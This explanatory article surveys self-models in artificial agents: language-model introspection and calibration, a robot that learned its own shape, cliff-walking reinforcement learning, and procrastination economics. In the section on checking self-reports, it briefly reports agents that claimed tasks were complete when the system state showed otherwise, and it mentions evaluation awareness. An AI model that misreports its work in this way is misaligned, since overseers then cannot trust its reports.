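# Self-knowledge and self-modelling in artificial agents and their effect on reasoning

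## What is a self-model?

A self-model is whatever an agent uses internally to predict or describe its own abilities, behavior and state, as well as what kind of thing it is and what situation it is in. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People are agents, but much of the recent research concerns artificial ones: robots, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models that use tools such as web browsers and code editors.

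The self-model's older and better-studied counterpart is the world model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict its environment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality that lets them try out alternatives before acting. Planning usually requires both models. Someone crossing a stream on stepping stones has to judge how far apart the stones are (world model) and how far she can jump (self-model), and she may fall in if she misjudges either.

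There is less agreement on what counts as having such a model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses of having a world model. In the weak sense, a system has one if a researcher can decode the state of the world from the system's internal workings. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, help cause the system's behavior, and generalize to new situations. The same distinction applies to self-models, since an agent can contain information about itself without using it.

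Some self-models are explicit. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes early work by Bongard and colleagues on a robot that learned a model of its body shape by comparing its motor commands with the sensations that followed. The robot then used the model to recover when its body changed. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal that reports no finding on this point, describes an agent that keeps a written record of its identity, goals, competence, uncertainty, current task and available tools. The agent consults this record before acting, and afterwards updates it only from evidence with a traceable source. Most self-models are much less orderly. In both people and language models, they are probably scattered across many habits and representations, and researchers have to infer them from behaviour.

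### Four kinds of content

**What I can do.** A driver who looks at a parking space and judges that she can park in it is using a model of her own ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked language models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before any attempt, and separately had them do the tasks.

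A self-model can include self-predictions, which are forecasts of what the agent will do rather than what it can do. A man who can get up at six may still put his alarm clock on the far side of the room because he expects to switch it off and go back to sleep. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user pushed back. They then compared the predictions with what the models did.

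**What state I am in.** *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as its everyday example, since people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built learning programs that move around small grid worlds and estimate whether they are in a state that the paper likens to pain. The programs make this estimate with a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden condition from a series of observations, and the estimate feeds into the reward they learn from. "Pain" here is the name of a learning signal, and the experiment gives no reason to think the programs felt anything.

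**What and where I am.** In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs", and he argues that no third-person description can replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* recounts another of his examples, in which an amnesiac lost in a library reads a detailed biography of himself. The amnesiac can learn every fact in the book and still not know that it is about him.

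A language model can be in a similar position. It may have been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and how companies test them, and still have to work out whether its current conversation is a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief that it is being tested.

### Where a language model could keep a self-model

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Developers first train it on text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In this stage, pretraining, the network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. In symbols, for tokens u, a window of k earlier tokens and weights Θ, training maximises

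Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ).

The result can continue any text but is not yet an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which van Duijn and colleagues divide into several steps. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. In preference tuning, people or other models judge its responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead.

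A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its context changes. The context is the text the model is currently working from: instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of any tools. As the network processes this text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. If h is that total and F is a layer's computation, the state after layer ℓ is h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)).

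A self-model could therefore sit in the weights, the activations or the context, and its location affects what it can hold and who can read it. Weights can hold lasting facts, such as that the model is an AI system made by a certain company. Activations can hold temporary ones, such as a signal that the answer being generated is a guess. The context can hold a written record, such as a log showing that the last three attempts failed. Anyone who can see the context can read that log as well as the model can, but researchers need special tools to inspect the activations.

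Two complications follow from how developers build these systems. Pretraining text contains many first-person accounts of inner life and many descriptions of AI, so a model can produce fluent statements about itself that are not based on any information about itself. It is also unclear what "itself" refers to. An agent built on a language model consists of the model plus a harness, the ordinary software around it that assembles prompts, calls tools and stores notes. The same model may fail a task alone and pass it with a good harness, so the correct answer to "can you do this?" depends on whether "you" means the model alone or the whole agent.

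### Self-knowledge and introspection

Self-knowledge is the correct part of a self-model, however the agent acquired it. Introspection is one way to acquire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that people can also learn about their own minds by reading psychology, looking at their faces in a mirror or noticing patterns in their past behaviour. Few philosophers would call it introspection when a man learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror.

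According to the encyclopedia, introspection must at minimum yield judgements about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Many philosophers add that it must be direct, detect a state that already existed, or take some deliberate effort. The condition about time matters most for AI research because it rules out forecasts. A voter may be able to introspect how she feels about the election today, but she cannot know by introspection alone that she will be miserable if her candidate loses in November. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, also distinguishes introspection from interoception and proprioception, the senses that inform people about their own bodies. A robot's joint sensors seem to belong with these senses.

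Researchers on language models use the word less consistently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reserves "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states and prefers "self-modelling" for knowledge of facts such as "given this request, I would refuse". Other researchers have called both "introspection". Lindsey's usage is clearer because the two abilities need different tests and a model could have either without the other.

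Researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) offers what it calls a lightweight definition: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues in response that this definition is too broad. Its example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can estimate its own temperature by noticing that its prose has become erratic, and the setting causally affects the estimate. But a different model can make the same estimate from the same prose, and in the paper's experiments models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

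The temperature case lacks privileged access, a route to facts about oneself that an equally informed outside observer does not have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with privileged access to her mental states is better placed than anyone else to know them. Song and colleagues make this idea testable. Under their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

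Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight one and works with four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the model must somehow register that it is in the state before reporting it. Lindsey admits that his experiments do not show this last criterion directly. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but its description may well not be grounded, because it could have learned the phrase in training without inspecting its own architecture.

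Privileged access means that an agent is better placed than an onlooker to know its own states, though it can still be wrong much of the time. It can also confabulate, giving a sincere-sounding account of its reasons or states that does not reflect their real causes. Whether access is privileged also depends on the onlooker. A researcher who can read a model's activations may know more about its state than the model can report.

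### Three questions to ask of a self-report

We can test whether a self-model is accurate about abilities and behaviour by comparing the system's reports with what happens. Van Duijn and colleagues mention agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the computer system showed that it was not. Reports about internal states are harder to check because there is often no independent record of those states. Lindsey gets around this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model what it notices.

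An agent's description of itself can be accurate without being specific to that agent. Blandfort and Pawar test for this in language models with a generic-subject control, in which they ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pushback, for questions in a range of academic subjects. It answered 0%, and gave the same answer about a capable AI assistant. Its real rate varied by subject, so a constant answer could not show where the rate was high or low.

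The control is more informative for some behaviours than for others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation in behaviour is specific to the individual model. The share is about 0.04 for which academic subjects are hard for a model, and about 0.97 for whether it keeps to policy when acting as an agent. Where models hardly differ, a generic answer is about as good as any answer could be. Someone who only wants a forecast may not care where it comes from, but finding out whether a particular model is an exception requires an answer more accurate than the generic one.

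**Does it change what the agent does?** Perry's discovery about the sugar changed his behaviour at once, but people often know something about themselves without acting on it. A traveller may know that packing always takes him two hours and still start an hour before his train leaves. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own thinking, from control, which is using that assessment to decide what to do next. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that there is less evidence of control than of monitoring in language models. A self-model can also affect action when it is false. A swimmer who wrongly believes that she cannot reach the far bank will not set out.

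### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

The accuracy of an agent's numerical confidence has three aspects that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A well-calibrated agent passes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of passing. Overconfidence is a coarser measure, the amount by which the average predicted success rate exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the agent will pass than to tasks it will fail.

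The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen task it passed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Suppose an agent predicts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and passes five. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It also has no discrimination (its AUROC is 0.5), because it gives the same estimate for the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails. The table compares this agent (A) with three others that also pass five tasks out of ten.

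| Agent | Confidence on the five it passes | Confidence on the five it fails | Average confidence minus success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30 points | 1 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Only C is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks. Although D is not overconfident on average, its forecasts are wrong for every task.

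The difference matters in practice when failure is penalized. In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and took away a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. An agent that accepts whenever its confidence is above 50% should do well if its confidence is accurate. Under that rule, A accepts all ten contracts and breaks even. B does the same, even though it ranks the tasks perfectly, because even its lowest confidence, 70%, is above the threshold. D accepts only the five contracts it will fail and loses five dollars.

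B's problem is the easiest to fix. Anyone who knows B's record can subtract 30 points from each of its estimates. B then accepts the five tasks it can do and earns five dollars. This kind of correction doesn't help A, because its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested fell between A and B. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

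These results also depend on when and how researchers measure a model's confidence. Confidence before an attempt helps an agent decide whether to begin, while confidence afterwards helps it decide whether to check its work. The two can differ for the same model on the same task. The percentage a model states in words may also differ from the probability its next-token predictions assign to the answer, so two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions about its calibration even if neither contains an error.

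## How does an agent use a model of itself to plan?

An agent that plans with a self-model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. If the outcome differs from the prediction, it corrects the model before planning again. For example, a woman who wants the salt from behind a wine glass might think of reaching straight across, foresee that her sleeve would catch the glass, and reach around it instead. If her hand then stops short of the salt, she can correct her estimate of how long her arm is.

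Let s be the current state and let a be a possible action. The model f predicts the next state, ŝ = f(s, a), and the agent chooses the action whose predicted result it values most. It then observes the actual next state s′ and adjusts f to reduce the error s′ − ŝ in future.

To plan a single movement, an agent often needs only a model of its body. For longer plans, it also needs a model of its own later choices. A chess player who sacrifices her queen to force checkmate in four moves assumes that she will find the other three. If she is likely to miss one, the sacrifice is a bad move for her, even if it would be good for a stronger player.

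### Forward models

In neuroscience, a "forward model" predicts the result of a motor command. Daniel Wolpert and his colleagues helped develop the idea for human movement in the 1990s. On their account, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict where the limb will go and what the movement will feel like. It needs the prediction because signals from the eyes and joints arrive too late to guide a fast movement.

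The brain can then compare the prediction with feedback from the senses. A skier who has just taken off her heavy boots lifts her feet too high at first, because her commands still suit legs with boots on. After a few steps, her brain has used the errors to correct the model and she walks normally.

*On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2000 paper by Wolpert and Ghahramani as evidence that animals need models of themselves to plan complex movements. Researchers can directly examine a robot's model of itself.

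### A robot that worked out its own shape

The classic example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. Most robots of the time relied on a model of their bodies that engineers had written by hand, which becomes wrong when a leg breaks. A damaged robot could instead learn to walk again by trial and error, but this takes many trials. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk hundreds of thousands of them, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

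The robot had eight motorized joints and sensors that measured the tilt of its body. It started with almost no information about how its parts fitted together, but it did have a physics simulator. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the researchers had therefore supplied a good deal of knowledge about mechanics in advance.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then produced 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with the eight parts joined in some arrangement, and adjusted them to reproduce the recorded tilt. Many different bodies could tilt the same way after a single movement, so the software searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most. The robot performed that movement, the software revised the candidates to fit all the data so far, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements the software kept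 the most accurate candidate.

To test whether choosing the movements mattered, the researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that used 16 random movements. The robot found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of the 30 runs when it chose movements on which its models disagreed, in 7 when it made all its random movements before any modelling, and in 8 when it revised its models after each random movement. So the benefit came from choosing informative movements, and alternating between moving and modelling added little by itself.

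Even the best method failed more often than it succeeded, and the robot could not check its model against its real body. But it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed with one another. Runs with more disagreement tended to have less accurate models, although the correlation was moderate (0.43). The researchers therefore planned with the model from the run whose candidates disagreed least.

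The software designed 30 gaits by trying out movements inside this model, and the researchers then ran each gait on the physical robot. The distances it covered differed from the predictions, probably because friction is hard to simulate. But the robot clearly tended to move forward, which it did not do when it moved at random.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted the cycle from its existing model, this time keeping the arrangement of the parts fixed and changing only their sizes. It estimated the length of the damaged leg, which was 9.7 cm, to within 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the versions that moved at random. Although the corrected model was still imperfect, the software used it to design a different gait, and the robot moved forward again.

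### When is a self-model worth having?

This early work left open how much a self-model helps compared with learning a task directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this in 2022 on six simulated robots of increasing complexity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One program learned movements directly from a fixed amount of experience. Another used the same amount to train a self-model, a neural network that predicted how the body would respond to motor commands, and then practised using the model's predictions.

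The self-model helped more as the robots gained degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move. With 1,000 recorded states per robot, degrees of freedom accounted for 90% of the variation in the benefit (R² = 0.90). A program that had learned to walk inside the self-model could also learn to jump without new data, because a model of how the legs move is useful for both.

Six robots are a small sample for estimating a trend, and they differed in more than their number of joints. The researchers also tested a real robot with 12 joints and reported an improvement of 3,000%. This figure is not very informative because the robot without a self-model never managed to walk forward, so almost any success would be a huge percentage improvement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the same advantage may have contributed to the evolution of self-awareness, but they did not test this.

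Researchers often switch off parts of a neural network to see what those parts do. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, used the results of such tests to train a self-model. The work mostly concerns a small artificial system with 24 components, whose roles Tomaszewski designed and then hid from the learning program. Software switched off each component alone, then some of them in pairs, and recorded how much the system's output changed. A predictor learned from these results to forecast the effect of switching off untested pairs.

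The average error of the forecasts fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56. In a separate experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs, and the error was about five times as large as with the correct results. The predictor had therefore learned about these particular components and not just the typical size of an effect.

The difficult cases are those in which components interact. If c(i) is the effect of switching off component i, the interaction between i and j is

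J(i, j) = c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j).

The interaction between two components is positive when they back each other up. Losing one of two house keys is a minor nuisance, but losing both is a serious problem. The interaction is negative when each component is useless without the other, as with a pair of shoes, where losing the second shoe does little further harm. The predictor learned to recognize backups well but mostly failed to recognize components that needed each other.

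Tomaszewski then tested whether the self-model improved decisions. The system had to choose which of six pairs it could switch off with the least damage. Choices were scored from 0 (the best available) to 1 (the worst). Random choices averaged 0.38, and choices based on the self-model averaged 0.26. A much simpler rule, which added up the recorded effects of the individual components, averaged 0.29, and its difference from the self-model was not statistically significant. Where backups mattered, the self-model scored 0.01 and the simple rule 0.33, but in ordinary cases the self-model scored 0.21 and the simple rule 0.01.

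The advantage also did not appear in one of the image-recognition networks that Tomaszewski tested. There, the system used a learned self-model to choose repairs that would protect it against damage, but across 82 runs it did no better than one that put the same effort into testing repairs directly.

Unlike Bongard's robot, this system gained nothing from a rule for choosing informative tests. The two results don't really conflict, because Tomaszewski's rule ranked the pairs in advance, without using disagreement between rival models. It is also debatable how far the network was experimenting on "itself", since the experimental software switched off the components and a separate program made the forecasts. The self-model therefore belonged to the whole system, not to the network alone.

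### Implicit self-models: the cliff

In all these examples the self-model is explicit, meaning that researchers can point to the component that makes predictions about the agent. An agent can also account for its own habits without such a component, as in cliff walking, an example Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use to teach reinforcement learning.

The agent moves around a grid, which is 4 cells high and 12 wide in the version in *Numerical Computing with Python*. It starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It usually makes the move it currently rates best, but 10% of the time it explores by picking one of the four directions at random. So at each step along the edge, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping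 off.

Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms, Q-learning (from 1989) and Sarsa (from 1994). Both store a number Q(s, a) for each cell s and move a, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it makes that move and then carries on to the goal. After each move, both shift this estimate towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus an estimate of what the next cell s′ is worth:

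Q-learning: r + maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the value of the best move available in the next cell, so it values each step as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the move the agent actually makes there, so its values take the agent's random moves into account.

Consider a cell on the edge, six moves from the goal. Its best move is to the right, with a value of −6, so Q-learning treats the cell as worth −6. Moving up or left wastes two moves (−8). Moving down costs 100 points for the fall and another 13 for the walk from the start (−113). The agent moves right 92.5% of the time and in each of the other directions 2.5% of the time, so on average the cell is worth

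0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) ≈ −8.8.

Sarsa doesn't do this calculation, but its estimates shift towards the average over many visits because it makes each move about this often. This figure allows for only one random move. As learning continues, the value of each cell comes to reflect the danger at all the later cells too, so the estimated values along the edge fall further.

Q-learning therefore learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, and Sarsa learns a longer path further up the grid. On the shortest path, the agent passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. Ignoring other random moves, its chance of falling on the way is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. After a fall it faces the same risk again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per trip, a loss of about 29 points. One row further up, the agent falls only if two random moves go wrong, and the chance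 is below 1%. The table gives approximate totals on these assumptions.

| Path | Moves | Average total with 10% exploration | Total with no exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −44 | −13 |
| One row further back | 15 | −16 | −15 |

While the agent explores, the detour loses it two points but saves it almost thirty. Once exploration stops, the agent no longer stumbles, so the detour has no benefit and Q-learning's path is better. If exploration fades out gradually while the agent is still learning, both algorithms end up with the path along the edge. The best path therefore depends on how much the agent explores as well as on the cliff.

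Sutton and Barto say that Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the best policy while following another. The idea that Sarsa has a model of its own random moves is an interpretation. Sarsa doesn't store the fact that it moves at random 10% of the time, and a sceptic could say that it only averages its past results. But its values are a self-model on the broad definition, because they contain information about the agent's own behaviour and the agent uses them to choose its actions.

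The implicit kind is harder to update when the agent's behaviour changes. Each of Sarsa's values combines the effects of the cliff's position and the agent's randomness, so if someone switches off exploration, Sarsa has to relearn those values from further experience. An agent with separate models of the grid and its own randomness could set the randomness to zero and work out the new best path at once. A variant called Expected Sarsa partly separates the two by using the agent's probability of making each move to calculate the average value of the next move directly. It keeps Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning on the cliff and usually learns somewhat better than Sarsa from the same experience.

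### Planning changes to oneself

Besides choosing movements or repairs, an agent might use a self-model to decide whether to change how it makes decisions, for instance by acquiring more memory or a faster processor. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that an agent with unlimited computation would have no reason to make such a change, but that a realistic agent needs a model of itself to evaluate one.

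Hibbard's argument begins with a proof that a hypothetical agent will never change its policy (its rule for choosing actions). At every step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from then on. It can calculate the expected value of every combination, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Suppose some other policy would do better than the current one. Then the other policy must do better after at least one possible observation. But the current policy, by definition, already picks the best combination of action and future policy after every possible observation. This is a contradiction, so no other policy can do better and the agent keeps the one it has.

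The proof also assumes that the outside world can affect the agent only through what it observes. Real agents meet neither this condition nor the one about computation, since they run on physical machines that other things can damage and can only approximate the best choice. More computing power could therefore help them, but they cannot easily calculate how much. A chess player cannot work out exactly which moves she would make if she were much stronger, because if she could, she would already be that strong. But she can learn from her past games that she plays better with an hour on the clock than with five minutes.

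Hibbard argues that an agent cannot use its existing prediction model to look ahead and judge whether a more accurate one would be better, so it has to learn the better model by looking back at its history. For agents with limited resources, he proposes a mathematical framework in which the agent models itself as well as its environment, so it can estimate the value of additional resources.

Hibbard also wants the self-model to help limited agents with another weakness: others may be able to predict them. His example is matching pennies, in which two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In his simulations, each player used a table of past play to predict the other, and tables grew with wins and shrank with losses. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. If a player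 has an accurate model and its opponent can predict it perfectly, it will forecast a loss whichever side it chooses. It could infer from that forecast that its opponent is predicting it, and start choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. It would then win half its games on average against any opponent.

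## Can accurate self-knowledge lead to a worse decision?

Accurate self-knowledge can lead to a worse decision. Economists have described situations in which an agent that correctly foresees its own weakness ends up worse off than one that wrongly expects to behave well. In cliff walking, by contrast, an agent did better by allowing for its own random steps.

*Doing It Now or Later* (Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, 1999) studies a person who must do something exactly once within a set number of weeks. Each week she can do it or wait, but she can't commit herself to a later date. Because she is biased towards the present, she counts this week's costs and rewards in full but multiplies all later ones by a number β, which is 1/2 in the paper's main examples. A cost of 10 next week therefore feels like 5 today. When next week arrives it feels like 10, and she may no longer want to do what she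 planned.

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two people with this bias. The "naif" believes she will be free of it from next week on. The "sophisticate" knows she will still have it and correctly predicts what she will do. They have the same preferences and differ only in their self-models.

### Foresight about a cost

Suppose each of them has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. The report is equally valuable whichever Saturday they choose, and its benefit comes later, so only the value of the missed film matters. Someone without the bias would write the report in the first week and miss the film worth 3.

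The table shows what each expects to pay if she waits, with the way it feels at the time in brackets.

| Week | Cost now | Naif expects | Sophisticate expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 in week 2 (2.5), so she waits | 5 in week 2 (2.5), so she waits |
| 2 | 5 | 8 in week 3 (4), so she waits | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she waits | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she would wait |
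| 4 | 13 | She has to write the report | She would have to write the report |

The naif loses 13 because each week she believes she will write the report the next week. The sophisticate works backwards from the end. She sees that she would put the report off in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would mean losing 13. She therefore writes it in week 2 and loses only 5. She still procrastinates for a week, but her self-knowledge saves her 8.

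### The same foresight about a reward

Now suppose each of them has a coupon for one of the four films, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Someone without the bias would wait for the last one.

| Week | Reward now | Naif expects | Sophisticate expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she waits | 5 in week 2 (2.5), so she uses the coupon |
| 2 | 5 | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she waits | 8 in week 3 (4), so she would use it |
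| 3 | 8 | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she uses the coupon | 13 in week 4 (6.5), so she would use it |
| 4 | 13 | She has already used it | She would have to use it |

This time the naif gets 8 and the sophisticate gets 3. The naif wrongly expects to hold out for the best film, but this mistake keeps her waiting for two weeks. The sophisticate knows that she would give in during week 3, so she sees no point in holding out in week 2, and therefore none in week 1 either.

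The sophisticate's forecasts are correct partly because she will keep making them. In week 2 she would use the coupon only because she would still predict her own weakness in week 3. If she could forget about that weakness after week 1, she would wait in week 2 and see the film worth 8. In week 1 that film would feel worth 4, which is better than 3, so she would wait then too.

Even a slight bias can be expensive. Suppose β is 0.9, and a $10 prize grows by 10% a week for 25 weeks, to $98.50. Waiting a week makes the prize 10% larger but feels like a loss of 1%. The sophisticate knows that she would take the prize next week if she waited, so she takes $10 now. The naif waits until week 24 and gets about $90. If the $10 is a bill growing at the same rate, the naif puts it off every week and pays $98.50, while the sophisticate pays $10 at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that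 as the bias approaches zero, the sophisticate's worst possible loss also approaches zero when costs are immediate but not when rewards are, and that the reverse is true for the naif.

These results depend on the agent having no way to commit herself in advance. In week 1 the sophisticate would commit to seeing the last film if she could, because at that point she values it at 6.5 and the current film at 3. The naif wouldn't bother, because she thinks she will wait anyway.

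Sometimes the situation provides a commitment. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the rewards over three weeks are 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticate takes the 6 and the naif takes the 11. With two coupons and a limit of one a week, the sophisticate skips the first week because that forces her to use one in each of the remaining weeks. She collects 32, while the naif uses hers in the first two weeks and collects 17. The sophisticate's self-model is equally accurate in both cases, but with two coupons she can use it to restrict what she does later.

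The model is deliberately extreme. Its naif doesn't learn from her broken plans, while O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. They also judge who is worse off from a long-run perspective that weighs all weeks equally. Other standards are possible, since the person's preferences differ from week to week. But in the example with one coupon for four films, the sophisticate does worse by week 1 preferences too. The bias in week 1 halves the value of later films, so the naif's 8 in week 3 is worth 4, while the sophisticate's immediate 3 is worth only 3.

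### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers use the case of Professor Procrastinate to discuss whether an agent who predicts that she will behave badly later should plan around that behaviour or simply behave better. Holly Smith devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used it in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) to defend one of the two main answers.

*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then neglects it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agrees, she will freely choose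 not to.

Actualists say she should decline because of what she would actually do after agreeing. Possibilists say she should agree because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

Actualism is attractive mainly because it gives weight to consequences. If the professor follows the possibilist's advice to agree, and then does what she was always going to do, the student gets nothing. The encyclopedia also describes someone invited to an ex-partner's wedding who would get drunk and ruin it for everyone. The best option would be for the guest to go and be pleasant, but most of us would want this guest to stay at home. A possibilist can reply that this confuses good advice with obligation. We might advise the guest to decline because we expect bad behaviour, and still think the guest ought to go and behave well.

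Possibilists also object that actualism lets people use a vice as an excuse. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen point out that it allows people to avoid taking on moral obligations. A conscientious colleague would have to help the student, but the professor may decline because she is unreliable. An actualist can answer that declining doesn't make her blameless. She still has a fault, and she could still do better by agreeing and doing the work.

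But the best of the professor's three complete courses of action is to agree and review the paper, so it seems that she ought to do that. Actualism implies that she also ought to decline, and she can't do both. Actualism also conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. For example, a teacher who ought to open the window and shut the door ought to open the window. Actualists have to say that the professor ought to agree and review the paper but ought not to agree, whereas possibilists can keep the principle.

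Jackson and Pargetter accept that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought, and argue that actualism doesn't. Their reply, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that the professor ought to decline only because she would neglect the paper if she agreed. If she does agree and does review it, then it was never true that she would neglect it, so she had no obligation to decline and has done everything she ought. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle what she should say to the student if she is sure that she won't do the work.

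In another passage, which *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, Jackson and Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to compare. An agent answers "Should I agree?" by comparing agreeing with declining, and "Should I agree and review it?" by comparing whole courses of action. On their view, the two questions have different answers because the options being compared are different.

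On a third view, securitism, what the professor should do depends on what she can bring about by what she intends now. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Probabilism* that an agent can secure a course of action if she can form an intention that would lead her to carry it out. If the professor would do the review after resolving now to spend Thursday morning on it, then agreeing and reviewing is an option, and she should take it. If she would neglect the paper whatever she resolved today, she should decline. This seems the most useful test for a planner, because it separates the failures she can prevent now from those she can't. It also means she shouldn't treat "I would neglect it" as fixed until she has considered whether a different intention would change it.

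### Can you predict a choice while making it?

The professor decides today and predicts what she will do next week. Some philosophers think she could not predict today's decision in the same way while she is making it. Isaac Levi defends two versions of this idea in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). In the weak version, someone choosing between options must regard each as a serious possibility. In the strong version, she should not assign any probabilities to them, apart from being certain that she will choose one of them.

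Levi argues for the strong version with a bet. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and somebody offers her a bet that pays $1 if she orders red. She can guarantee a win by ordering the wine she already wants, so she gains at any price below $1 and breaks even at $1, which makes $1 her fair price. If her fair price for a bet measures her probability, she must be certain that she will order red. But then white is no longer a serious possibility. Principles of rational choice are supposed to narrow down a set of options, and here there would be only one. Levi concludes that she should not assign a probability to her own choice.

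Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the link between bets and probabilities. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. Because the bet changes his chance of falling asleep, its fair price doesn't measure how confident he was without it. A bet on one's own choice has the same problem, since the bet can change the choice.

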